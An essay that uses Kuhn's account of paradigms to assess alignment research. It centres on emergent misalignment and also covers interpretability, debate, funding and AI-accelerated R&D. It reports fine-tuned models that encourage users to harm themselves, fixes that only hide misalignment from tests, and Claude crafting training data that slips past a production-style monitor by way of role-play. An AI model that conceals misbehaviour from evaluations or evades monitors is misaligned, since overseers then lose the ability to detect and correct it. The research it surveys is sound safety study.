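In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. The model then also behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. They called this *emergent misalignment*. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model encouraged users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and called for the end of humanity. On eight selected questions it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. The effect largely disappeared if the users in the training examples said they needed insecure code for a class.

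Other researchers copied the experiment almost at once, because its steps are easy to reuse. They choose a narrow set of training data, train a model on it, ask it unrelated questions, have another model score the answers, and count the bad ones. They have produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice, and rewards for cheating on tasks. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses the test as a standard procedure, with 56 questions and up to 1,000 answers to each. It counts an answer as misaligned if GPT-4o scores it below 30.

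Newcomers are learning the pattern too. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), written with the support of a research fellowship, tests whether training a model on specially written documents can prevent emergent misalignment when the model learns to cheat, and finds that it can't. Interpretability researchers have also taken up the problem and look for its cause inside the affected models. By these signs, emergent misalignment became an exemplar within about a year.

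Researchers agree that the effect is real, and many teams have reproduced it. That is a good sign in a field where *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* found that none of ten papers mentioned an independent replication or outside audit of the main claim. But few papers can cite a replication of a result they are just announcing, so this finding is weak evidence of how often replication happens later.

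Researchers agree much less about the size of the effect. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers in several ways and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether an answer exactly at the threshold counted. When they trained a model on harmless but odd data, the rate was 5.9% for unpopular aesthetic preferences and 4.5% for answers about excrement.

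Domingues and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Gupta's, built a better test. They trained eight models on thirteen datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour with 3,202 items. They excluded items too close to the training data and checked that the models hadn't simply become less capable. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained comparison models on the same questions with good answers. These comparison models hardly became misaligned, so fine-tuning by itself doesn't cause the effect, although Gupta's results suggest that strange but harmless data can cause some of it. Models with the same overall rate of misbehaviour often misbehaved in quite different ways, which can't be seen from the single number usually reported.

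Researchers still dispute the cause. Some think the training strengthens an "evil persona" that the model already contains, some think the model picks up on the intentions implied by the data, and others attribute it to the training process. Domingues and colleagues point out that these explanations make different predictions, but nobody can compare them properly because each rests on different models, data and methods.

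Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tried to predict the effect before training. They measured how close the original model's internal representation of a test question was to its average representation of the training questions. The closer it was, the worse the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and badness across twelve combinations of model and data. They averaged scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the network layer that gave the best result, so predictions about single questions would probably be less accurate.

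Their results also count against some of the explanations. Rewriting the training data, for instance from medical advice into computer code with the same content, reduced the effect by 52.5% on average. Other researchers had found that models trained on different harmful data changed in nearly the same internal direction. Li and colleagues found this for medical and financial advice (a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical), but not for medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned.

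Proposed fixes have the same problem as the measurements. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of April 2026* (2026) lists three methods that suppress the effect, including mixing in other training data. But Domingues and colleagues cite work in which some fixes only hid it. The models passed the usual tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled their training data. Researchers who rely on those tests could believe they had solved the puzzle when they hadn't.

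Some of this work fits Masterman's description of premature normal science. A researcher can always pick another strange dataset, reuse the eight questions and report a new rate. Domingues and colleagues complain that researchers have collected more examples but barely changed how they measure them. Gupta and colleagues cite Kuhn and think research on human-like failures such as deception is still pre-paradigmatic, but they also find that its studies share a four-stage workflow. A shared workflow is weaker than a shared model solution, because researchers can follow the same steps without agreeing on what counts as success.

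Other researchers are doing more with the pattern than adding examples. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tries to predict from a dataset whether training on it will cause misalignment. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) reports using the pattern to test a safety measure. The researchers told Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned but would get past a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. After enough practice against the monitor, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play. The study adapts the original experiment to a new problem with a recognisable solution, as an exemplar should allow. It also suggests that developers can't yet prevent the effect just by screening for data that looks harmful.

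### Kuhn's conditions

Kuhn's four conditions of maturity help show how reliable these exemplars are. All four groups make some concrete predictions, so they meet the first condition for at least a narrow range of cases. The groups differ more on the second condition, consistent success.

Agent-foundations theorems always hold for the programs they describe, but the theorists can't yet predict much about trained AI systems. It may be fairer to judge this work as mathematics, since it doesn't try to explain natural phenomena, and by that standard it does well. The toy model of superposition gives reliable predictions about toy networks, but sparse autoencoders have had mixed success on real ones. Learning from comparisons usually works when people can judge the answers. Debate has worked in many experiments, but researchers can't predict when it will.

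The third condition is a theory behind the predictions, and neither debate nor emergent misalignment fully meets it. Debate started from a theory of why it should work, but its experimental results don't yet follow that theory closely. Research on emergent misalignment grew out of a surprising result that others could reproduce, and it still lacks a theory. Li and colleagues can predict roughly where the misbehaviour will appear, but they haven't explained why training on bad code should produce any.

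Kuhn's fourth condition, that better predictions should sometimes demand the greatest talent, has become harder to apply now that AI agents have begun doing alignment research. In *weak-to-strong supervision*, a laboratory version of the oversight problem, researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's answers. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and a score of 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that a team of AI agents working as researchers achieved a score of 0.97. If the teacher gets 60% right and the strong model could reach 80%, that score means it reaches 79.4%. Anthropic has also reported that AI agents found ways to reduce common alignment failures, such as deception, that worked better than experienced researchers' ideas.

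These agents could improve because they had a score to aim at. Calculating the weak-to-strong score requires already having the correct answers, but scalable oversight is meant for cases in which nobody has them. A score of 0.97 means that the agents nearly solved the laboratory problem, but it doesn't measure how close anyone is to supervising a system that knows more than its supervisors.

Most of these exemplars have the same difficulty. Researchers can check their results on a toy problem, but they can't yet make a comparable check on the systems they worry about most. Korznikov and colleagues could count the features an autoencoder found because they had planted those features themselves, and people who run debates choose questions whose answers they know. By contrast, when Huygens moved from Galileo's pendulum to a swinging rod, anyone could hang the rod beside a pendulum two-thirds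 as long and see whether they kept time. Work on emergent misalignment partly avoids the difficulty because researchers can see what a model does, but they make the model misaligned on purpose and can't be sure that misalignment would arise the same way by accident.

The verdicts are therefore mixed, even within groups:

| Group | Best candidate | As a pattern for further work | On the problem the group exists to solve | Verdict |
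|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | FairBot's proof of cooperation | researchers extend it, and proofs settle whether they have succeeded | says little yet about trained AI systems | reliable but very narrow exemplar; logical induction is more admired than copied |
| Mechanistic interpretability | toy model of superposition | newcomers rebuild it, and researchers adapt it to new questions | sparse autoencoders have done poorly on real networks | strong exemplar for toy networks, weak for real ones |
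| Human feedback and scalable oversight | learning from comparisons; debate | both have many variations | comparisons fail when people can't judge the answers; debate gives mixed results | reliable exemplar for feedback, weak one for oversight |
| Deliberately misaligned research models | emergent misalignment | many teams reproduce it, but disagree about its size, cause and cure | helps to test defences, but may not resemble accidental misalignment | real but young exemplar, with some premature normal science |

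## Three descriptions of alignment compared, and what each would change

Researchers who call alignment preparadigmatic usually mean that the whole field lacks something other sciences have, but they disagree about what. They seldom judge it group by group. A member of the team that runs LessWrong once said that most people who use the word don't seem to have read Kuhn.

### No agreed concepts or methods

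The most common description is that alignment is pre-paradigmatic. *Pre-paradigmatic*, from the agent-foundations group Dovetail, defines the word as having "no generally agreed-upon set of concepts, theories, methods etc", and applies it to alignment in general as well as to agent foundations. Dovetail therefore presents many of its research problems as searches for definitions, or as "deconfusion", which means working out what a question means before trying to answer it.

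John Wentworth concluded from the same idea in 2021 that, because alignment researchers don't share a set of "frames", newcomers will have to spend a lot of effort explaining their own frames, tools and strategy. Wentworth thought these explanations help spread ideas and eventually create a paradigm.

Dovetail is right about the field as a whole. Someone who proves theorems about FairBot and someone who trains sparse autoencoders share few concepts and no methods. But cardiologists and psychiatrists don't share many methods either, and nobody calls medicine preparadigmatic. We would expect a lack of shared methods if alignment consists of several specialties. Within some of the groups, researchers do share methods. For example, people who study superposition agree about what a feature is in a toy network and how to tell whether the network has recovered it.

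The description fits agent foundations best. Its researchers are still looking for definitions of central terms such as "agent" and "goal", except in the narrow work on programs that read each other's code. The description also fits the dispute between agent foundations and human feedback, because the two groups disagree about what a solution to alignment would have to do.

### Solving problems that rivals recognise

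Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, thinks Wentworth's advice rests on a misreading of Kuhn. Kwa defines a paradigm as "an approach to solving problems which has been proven to work". On this reading, an approach becomes a paradigm when it solves a few problems that practitioners, including those who favour other approaches, already consider urgent. Kwa therefore thinks researchers should find out which problems the other camps care about and solve some of them by their own methods, rather than explain their outlooks to one another until they all settle on an average. Kwa names five people whose camps a researcher might try to impress, among them Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Kwa later added that researchers first have to develop their own approach far enough to solve something.

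Franklin's success fits this reading. Every school of electricians had heard of the Leyden jar and wanted to know how it worked, so an explanation could impress even people who disliked the theory behind it. Writers on the nature of light had no such shared problem, since each school favoured different observations. Kwa's advice therefore works only if the camps already agree that some problem is urgent.

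Emergent misalignment may be the nearest thing in alignment to the Leyden jar, since it interests more than one group and still has no agreed explanation. A good explanation might win over people in several groups, as Franklin's did. It would probably do less to persuade agent-foundations researchers, who worry mainly about systems much more capable than the ones that show the effect. By contrast, all the groups accept that learning from comparisons works, but the theorists never thought that teaching a system easily judged tasks was the hard part.

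A survey could test Kwa's description. Researchers from each group would read short summaries of the same results, without the authors' names, and say which ones solved a problem they considered important. If some results scored highly in every group, the field would have the kind of achievements that can produce a consensus. A participant in the LessWrong discussion proposed a related way to check whether researchers' judgments track real progress, which is to find out how highly they first rated the old results they now value most.

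### A new paradigm within computer science

Around the end of 2022, a philosophy student posted a seminar paper on the Effective Altruism Forum that described AI safety as a field evolving into its own paradigm within computer science. The student later published a book chapter on the same theme. The seminar paper accepts that the field was then pre-paradigmatic, and lists three main directions of research: agent foundations; "prosaic" alignment, which tries to align systems built with roughly the methods of the time; and assistance games, in which an AI system helps a person whose goal it has to learn from what the person does.

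The paper compares these researchers to alchemists, who shared an aim but were confused about their methods. It expects a mature field of AI safety to select its own problems, assure researchers that solutions exist, and look for quantitative laws. It treats new university courses and the growing number of researchers, then about 400, as signs that the field would mature. Kuhn did associate specialist journals, societies and a place in the curriculum with a group first accepting a single paradigm.

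Universities have become more welcoming since then. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the AI professor David Krueger recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studied interpretability's two communities, now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" and says universities have no shortage of students for it.

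This is good evidence of a growing community but weak evidence of a mature paradigm, since sociology has had journals, degrees and conferences for a century without agreeing on model solutions. Growth inside computer science could even be evidence against alignment getting a paradigm "of its own", because alignment groups might become ordinary branches of machine learning, which take their standards from the wider discipline. Students' exercises would help to distinguish these outcomes. If courses in different universities teach the same solved alignment problems, such as the toy model of superposition, students are learning the field's own exemplars. If they mostly teach general methods for training and testing models, alignment is only the topic to which students apply them.

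The paper also claims that solving alignment requires reaching normal science. This is too strong as a general claim about practical problems. Edward Jenner showed in 1796 that infection with cowpox protects people from smallpox, long before anyone had a mature science of infection. But Jenner could expose a vaccinated boy to smallpox and see that he stayed well. Alignment researchers who hope to succeed without a mature science would need an equally direct test.

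### Several paradigms inside a wider framework

Adam Shimi disagreed in 2021 with colleagues who had said, mostly in private conversations, that alignment ought to become paradigmatic. Shimi saw two ways to give the field a single paradigm and thought both were mistakes. Researchers could choose one abstraction, such as agency, and study it until the answer to alignment became obvious. But that might take decades, and a field's first paradigm is often badly suited to questions that later ones treat as fundamental. Or they could fix their assumptions about what AI systems will be like and what good behaviour is, and work only within them, but Shimi thought nobody knew enough to choose those assumptions.

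Shimi proposed a framework that leaves room for several paradigms. It starts with the deliberately vague instruction "Make AIs well-behaved". Some researchers work on what "AIs" and "well-behaved" should mean, others work out what follows from a proposed meaning, and others adopt a meaning and look for solutions. A single paper can do more than one of these. *Logical Induction*, for example, proposes a standard for good reasoning under logical uncertainty and proves that a program can meet it.

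The framework helps show where agent-foundations and human-feedback researchers disagree. Feedback researchers mostly use "AIs" to mean language models that people can train and test now, while agent-foundations researchers mean any system capable enough to pursue its goals against opposition. Each group can be making progress on its own version of the instruction.

But the framework contains no solved problem, so it can't serve as an exemplar. One commenter told Shimi that proposing a structure for the whole field was itself an attempt to make alignment paradigmatic, and Shimi basically agreed. Another doubted that many people held the view Shimi was attacking. The participants resolved most of their disagreement by explaining what they meant by a paradigm.

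### Engineering as the better comparison

Kwa has also objected to using Kuhn at all. In a comment written when researchers had few artificial agents to study, Kwa called the idea of preparadigmatic science overrated compared with "case studies of complex engineering like the Apollo program", and gave five reasons:

- Kuhn's ideas rest mainly on the case studies in his book, and nobody has defined "paradigm" and "normal science" precisely enough to test them on data since the 1960s.
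- Words like "preparadigmatic" often cause misunderstandings.
- AI safety aims to produce a particular artefact, a superintelligence that is good for humanity, so its researchers agree about ends and are confused only about means.
- Theories of agents will probably be messy, like biology, so more of the work will remain after researchers understand the main ideas.
- Without artificial agents, researchers couldn't develop theories of agency that make testable predictions.

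The point about evidence is fair. Price, Beaver and Crane showed that small research communities exist, but not that exemplars hold them together. The point about agents is out of date, because researchers now have plenty of agents. Kwa expected Kuhn's ideas to become more useful as people learned to measure agency and misalignment, so this point now partly supports Kuhn.

The claim about ends matters most. Rocket engineers who disagree about an engine still agree on what would show that it works. In the early 1960s, the F-1 engine, built for the rocket that took astronauts to the moon, tended to develop violent pressure waves that could destroy it. Engineers had no theory good enough to prevent the waves by design, but they didn't have to settle the foundations of combustion before fixing the engine. They set off small bombs in running engines to start the waves, then changed the plate that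 injects the fuel until the waves died out by themselves within a tenth of a second.

The people who train misaligned models also cause failures deliberately to study them. But the F-1 engineers tested the same kind of engine that would fly, at full power and with nobody on board, while alignment researchers have to test weaker systems than the ones that worry them. Feedback researchers tend to think results from the weaker systems will carry over, and agent-foundations researchers tend to think they won't. So the two groups don't yet agree on what a successful test would be, even if they want the same outcome.

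The choice between Kuhn and Apollo therefore depends partly on how hard alignment is. Chris Olah has drawn a scale of possible difficulty that runs from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP (an open question about the limits of computation), to impossible. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) uses Olah's scale to explain why someone can consider most current models "pretty well aligned" and still be very worried about future ones. If alignment is about as hard as Apollo, a large project with good tests may be enough. But if it is more like P versus NP, researchers may need ideas that no present group has, and a project organised around present methods could fail even if it is well run.

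Having several approaches to alignment would be harmless if they were interchangeable, as loops and recursion are in programming. A programmer can add up a list of numbers with a loop, which keeps a running total, or with recursion, which adds the first number to the total of the rest. The two lead to quite different ways of writing software, but computer scientists can prove that anything one can compute, the other can too, so programmers can choose whichever is convenient. Nobody has shown a similar equivalence in alignment, for example that a model which passes an interpretability test would also pass a debate.

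Kwa's objection does little to weaken the idea of an exemplar, because engineers also learn from earlier solutions. It is a stronger objection to Kuhn's conditions of maturity, which he meant for fields that explain natural phenomena.

### Disagreements about words and about facts

Much of the dispute over "preparadigmatic" comes from using one word for different things:

| Description | What "paradigm" means in it | Who would have to share it | What would count against it |
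|---|---|---|---|
| No agreed concepts or methods | concepts, theories and methods, close to a disciplinary matrix | the whole field | different groups defining their main terms alike and using each other's methods |
| Approaches that compete by solving problems | a problem-solving approach that works, close to an exemplar | people in different camps | a consensus that forms without any widely admired solution |
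| A field becoming a paradigm | both, together with institutions | a new community within computer science | students learning only general machine-learning methods |

Dovetail and Kwa can both be right, because a field can lack common concepts while one of its groups has an approach that works. Two people can check whether they disagree by restating their claims without the word "paradigm" and naming the group they mean. "Alignment has no paradigm" might become "alignment researchers have no common set of concepts", and "interpretability has a paradigm" might become "interpretability researchers learn from the toy model of superposition", and both of those can be true.

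Some disagreements remain after this treatment, including whether methods that work on present systems will work on much more capable ones. The most optimistic researchers think success with present systems would be nearly enough, and the most pessimistic think it tells us nothing. Experiments can narrow this disagreement. Researchers could test a method of oversight on a series of increasingly capable models, keeping the same human judges, and both sides could predict how well the method will do before each new model. If it keeps working as well as the optimists predicted, the pessimists should become less confident. This can't fully settle the matter, since a system might behave well until it is capable enough to gain from behaving badly, but it would be more informative than further debate about paradigms.

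Researchers also disagree about whether a later breakthrough will make most current work irrelevant. Some think this is bound to happen before superintelligence, because present methods don't address the central problem. Others point out that in computer chess and mechanical engineering, many small improvements have added up and major upheavals have been rare. Until this is settled, people can check how much of the work from five years ago is still in use.

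### Choosing training

A newcomer who accepts Dovetail's description has reason to spend a long time on definitions and on explaining their own outlook, as Wentworth advised. A newcomer who accepts Kwa's should learn a method that works and then apply it to a problem that other groups care about. Someone who expects alignment to become an ordinary part of computer science might prefer a doctorate in machine learning to a short programme run by alignment researchers.

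The groups differ so much that a newcomer's choice of supervisor matters more than the choice between these general strategies. Newcomers can ask which solved problem they would learn to adapt, and what happened when earlier students adapted it. In mechanistic interpretability they would learn a definite skill, but would need to try it on a real network before concluding that it carries over. In agent foundations, outside narrow topics like program cooperation, they will have fewer examples to copy and will probably do more of the conceptual work alone.

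The popularity of a research direction is some evidence that it is productive, but not reliable evidence. Interpretability and scalable oversight have attracted many teams, and a direction that attracts nobody else for years may well be unproductive. But people also join a line of work because it is easy to join, which is how premature normal science spreads. A newcomer could partly guard against this by learning a model solution from a second group. Someone who understands both debate and autoencoders can at least notice when one group treats as settled something the other has good reason to doubt.

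### Judging another group's work

An editor could send any alignment paper to any competent researcher if the field had one paradigm, but if it has several specialties, the reviewer needs to know the model solutions in the paper's specialty. For example, an interpretability researcher can check that a new theorem about FairBot is clearly stated, but probably can't tell whether it is a real advance on the previous theorem.

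Reviewers from rival schools may understand a paper and still think it answers the wrong question. Suppose an agent-foundations researcher reviews an experiment in which debate makes human judges more accurate. The reviewer can ask whether the experiment supports its conclusion about those judges and questions, and separately whether it supports any claim about systems far more capable than people. It would be a mistake to reject the paper only because such systems might fool any judge, since that would require one paper to settle the whole dispute between the schools. It would also be a mistake to accept a sweeping claim about superintelligence because the statistics are sound.

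Members of the LessWrong team have discussed better ways to evaluate the field's research, including a new journal and a voting system in which respected users' votes count for more. One of them worried that researchers would start working to raise their scores and copying one another's opinions. That danger is greater when nobody can check the work against the systems it is meant for, because people then have less besides popularity to judge it by.

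### Spreading the money or concentrating it

A funder's choice depends on how the approaches are related. In a made-up case, an approach has a 40% chance of solving the problem if it gets all the money, and two approaches have a 30% chance each if they split it. The second half of the money adds less than the first, as it often does in research.

If the approaches are rivals whose assumptions can't both be true, at most one can succeed, so splitting gives a 30% + 30% = 60% chance of success, which is much better than concentrating. If they are independent and either would be enough, splitting gives 1 − 0.7² = 51%. If they are specialties and the problem needs both, splitting gives only 0.3² = 9%, but concentrating gives 0%.

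Rivalry is therefore a reason to spread funding. The main argument for concentrating it is that a group may need a certain size to make progress. If half the money gave each rival only a 15% chance, splitting would give 30% in total, and the funder should pick one. If Kuhn was right about the size of productive communities, a group may not have to be very large. But training frontier models costs far more than proving theorems, and a sum that would support a theoretical group for years could be too little for an experimental one.

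Funders who expect small improvements to add up should pay for many people to work in parallel on current methods. Those who expect a breakthrough to make most of that work obsolete should keep some money for people looking for what Masterman called a deeper, cruder paradigm. They could also pay for work that examines the assumptions behind each approach, since few researchers have much reason to examine their own.

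### Waiting with a deadline

A funder who paid only for research that accepts one set of fundamentals, hoping to speed things up, would be "legislating agreement", which Kuhn rejected. The electricians agreed after Franklin's success and partly because of it, so imposing agreement first would leave out the success that helped produce it. When Kuhn advised immature fields to wait, he was quoting a sentence he had earlier written about mathematical theories in science. He thought maturity was worth struggling for as well as waiting for, so he didn't mean that researchers should be idle.

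The study of light went many centuries without a shared paradigm. Alignment researchers may have much less time, because AI systems could become dangerous before anyone knows how to align them. The most direct evidence of how fast AI development is moving is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

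The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks and falling to 1.4 when they include models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But the review finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, so a developer could pass such a deadline without noticing.

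Doubling the overall pace requires much more than doubling the researchers' work. Cotra (2026) argues roughly as follows in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Better methods improve capabilities at a rate *s*, and more computing power for training improves them at a rate *c*. If *c* stays the same, doubling *s* + *c* means raising *s* to 2*s* + *c*, which is 2 + *c*/*s* times its old value. If *c* is between half of *s* and all of it, methods have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments doesn't change, the work has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. The easy ideas also run out sooner, so Cotra guesses that AI now multiplies the researchers' work by about ten. Anthropic staff informally put it at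 about twelve.

Others doubt that AI is this useful in ordinary work. METR also measures the length of task, in human working time, that AI models can complete, and has found that this length doubles about every four months. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared projections from that trend with data from inside two companies. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the projected length was 33 times what OpenAI had found and 41 times what Google had found. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human working times could make the task lengths wrong by a factor of 2.3. The trend on METR's tasks therefore looks solid, but how far it applies to real research is much less clear.

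The most interesting result for Kuhn's account is that AI does some kinds of research better than others. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) included some tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but training them to choose a new research direction is harder.

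This is close to Kuhn's distinction between solving puzzles and deciding what the puzzles should be. AI speeds up research most where a community already has problems whose solutions it can recognise. Capabilities research has many such problems. Alignment has some, which is why AI agents could do so well on weak-to-strong supervision. Agents will probably help least with the questions that divide alignment's schools, such as what would count as success.

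The electricians give a rough idea of how much this matters. Thirty years passed between Gray's discovery of conduction and Symmer's two-fluid theory, by which time electricians largely agreed on Franklin's results. Suppose alignment needs thirty years of work at the old pace, and AI makes a fraction *p* of it ten times as fast. The work then takes 30 × (1 − *p* + *p*/10) years, which is 16.5 years if *p* is a half and 5.7 years if *p* is nine-tenths. Even a large speed-up leaves a long wait if much of the work depends on judgment that AI can't yet supply. A better model could supply that judgment, but it would probably also bring the deadline closer.

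Kuhn's account doesn't explain how to make a field mature in time, but it can help researchers decide where to use AI and where to keep people. Agents can search for proofs, reproduce experiments and try variations on emergent misalignment. People would do better to check whether a score measures what they care about and to get rival schools to commit to predictions. A deadline also makes the constant criticism that Kuhn favoured for proto-sciences more valuable, because hundreds of agents can do a lot of premature normal science before anyone notices that the example they are copying doesn't fit.

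Governments and developers could also postpone the deadline by slowing AI development. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that people were already calling for a slowdown when METR published its finding. A slowdown would give researchers more time for the work that AI speeds up least. It would also delay tests of whether their methods carry over to more capable models, unless developers let alignment researchers study those models before releasing them or using them to build the next ones.
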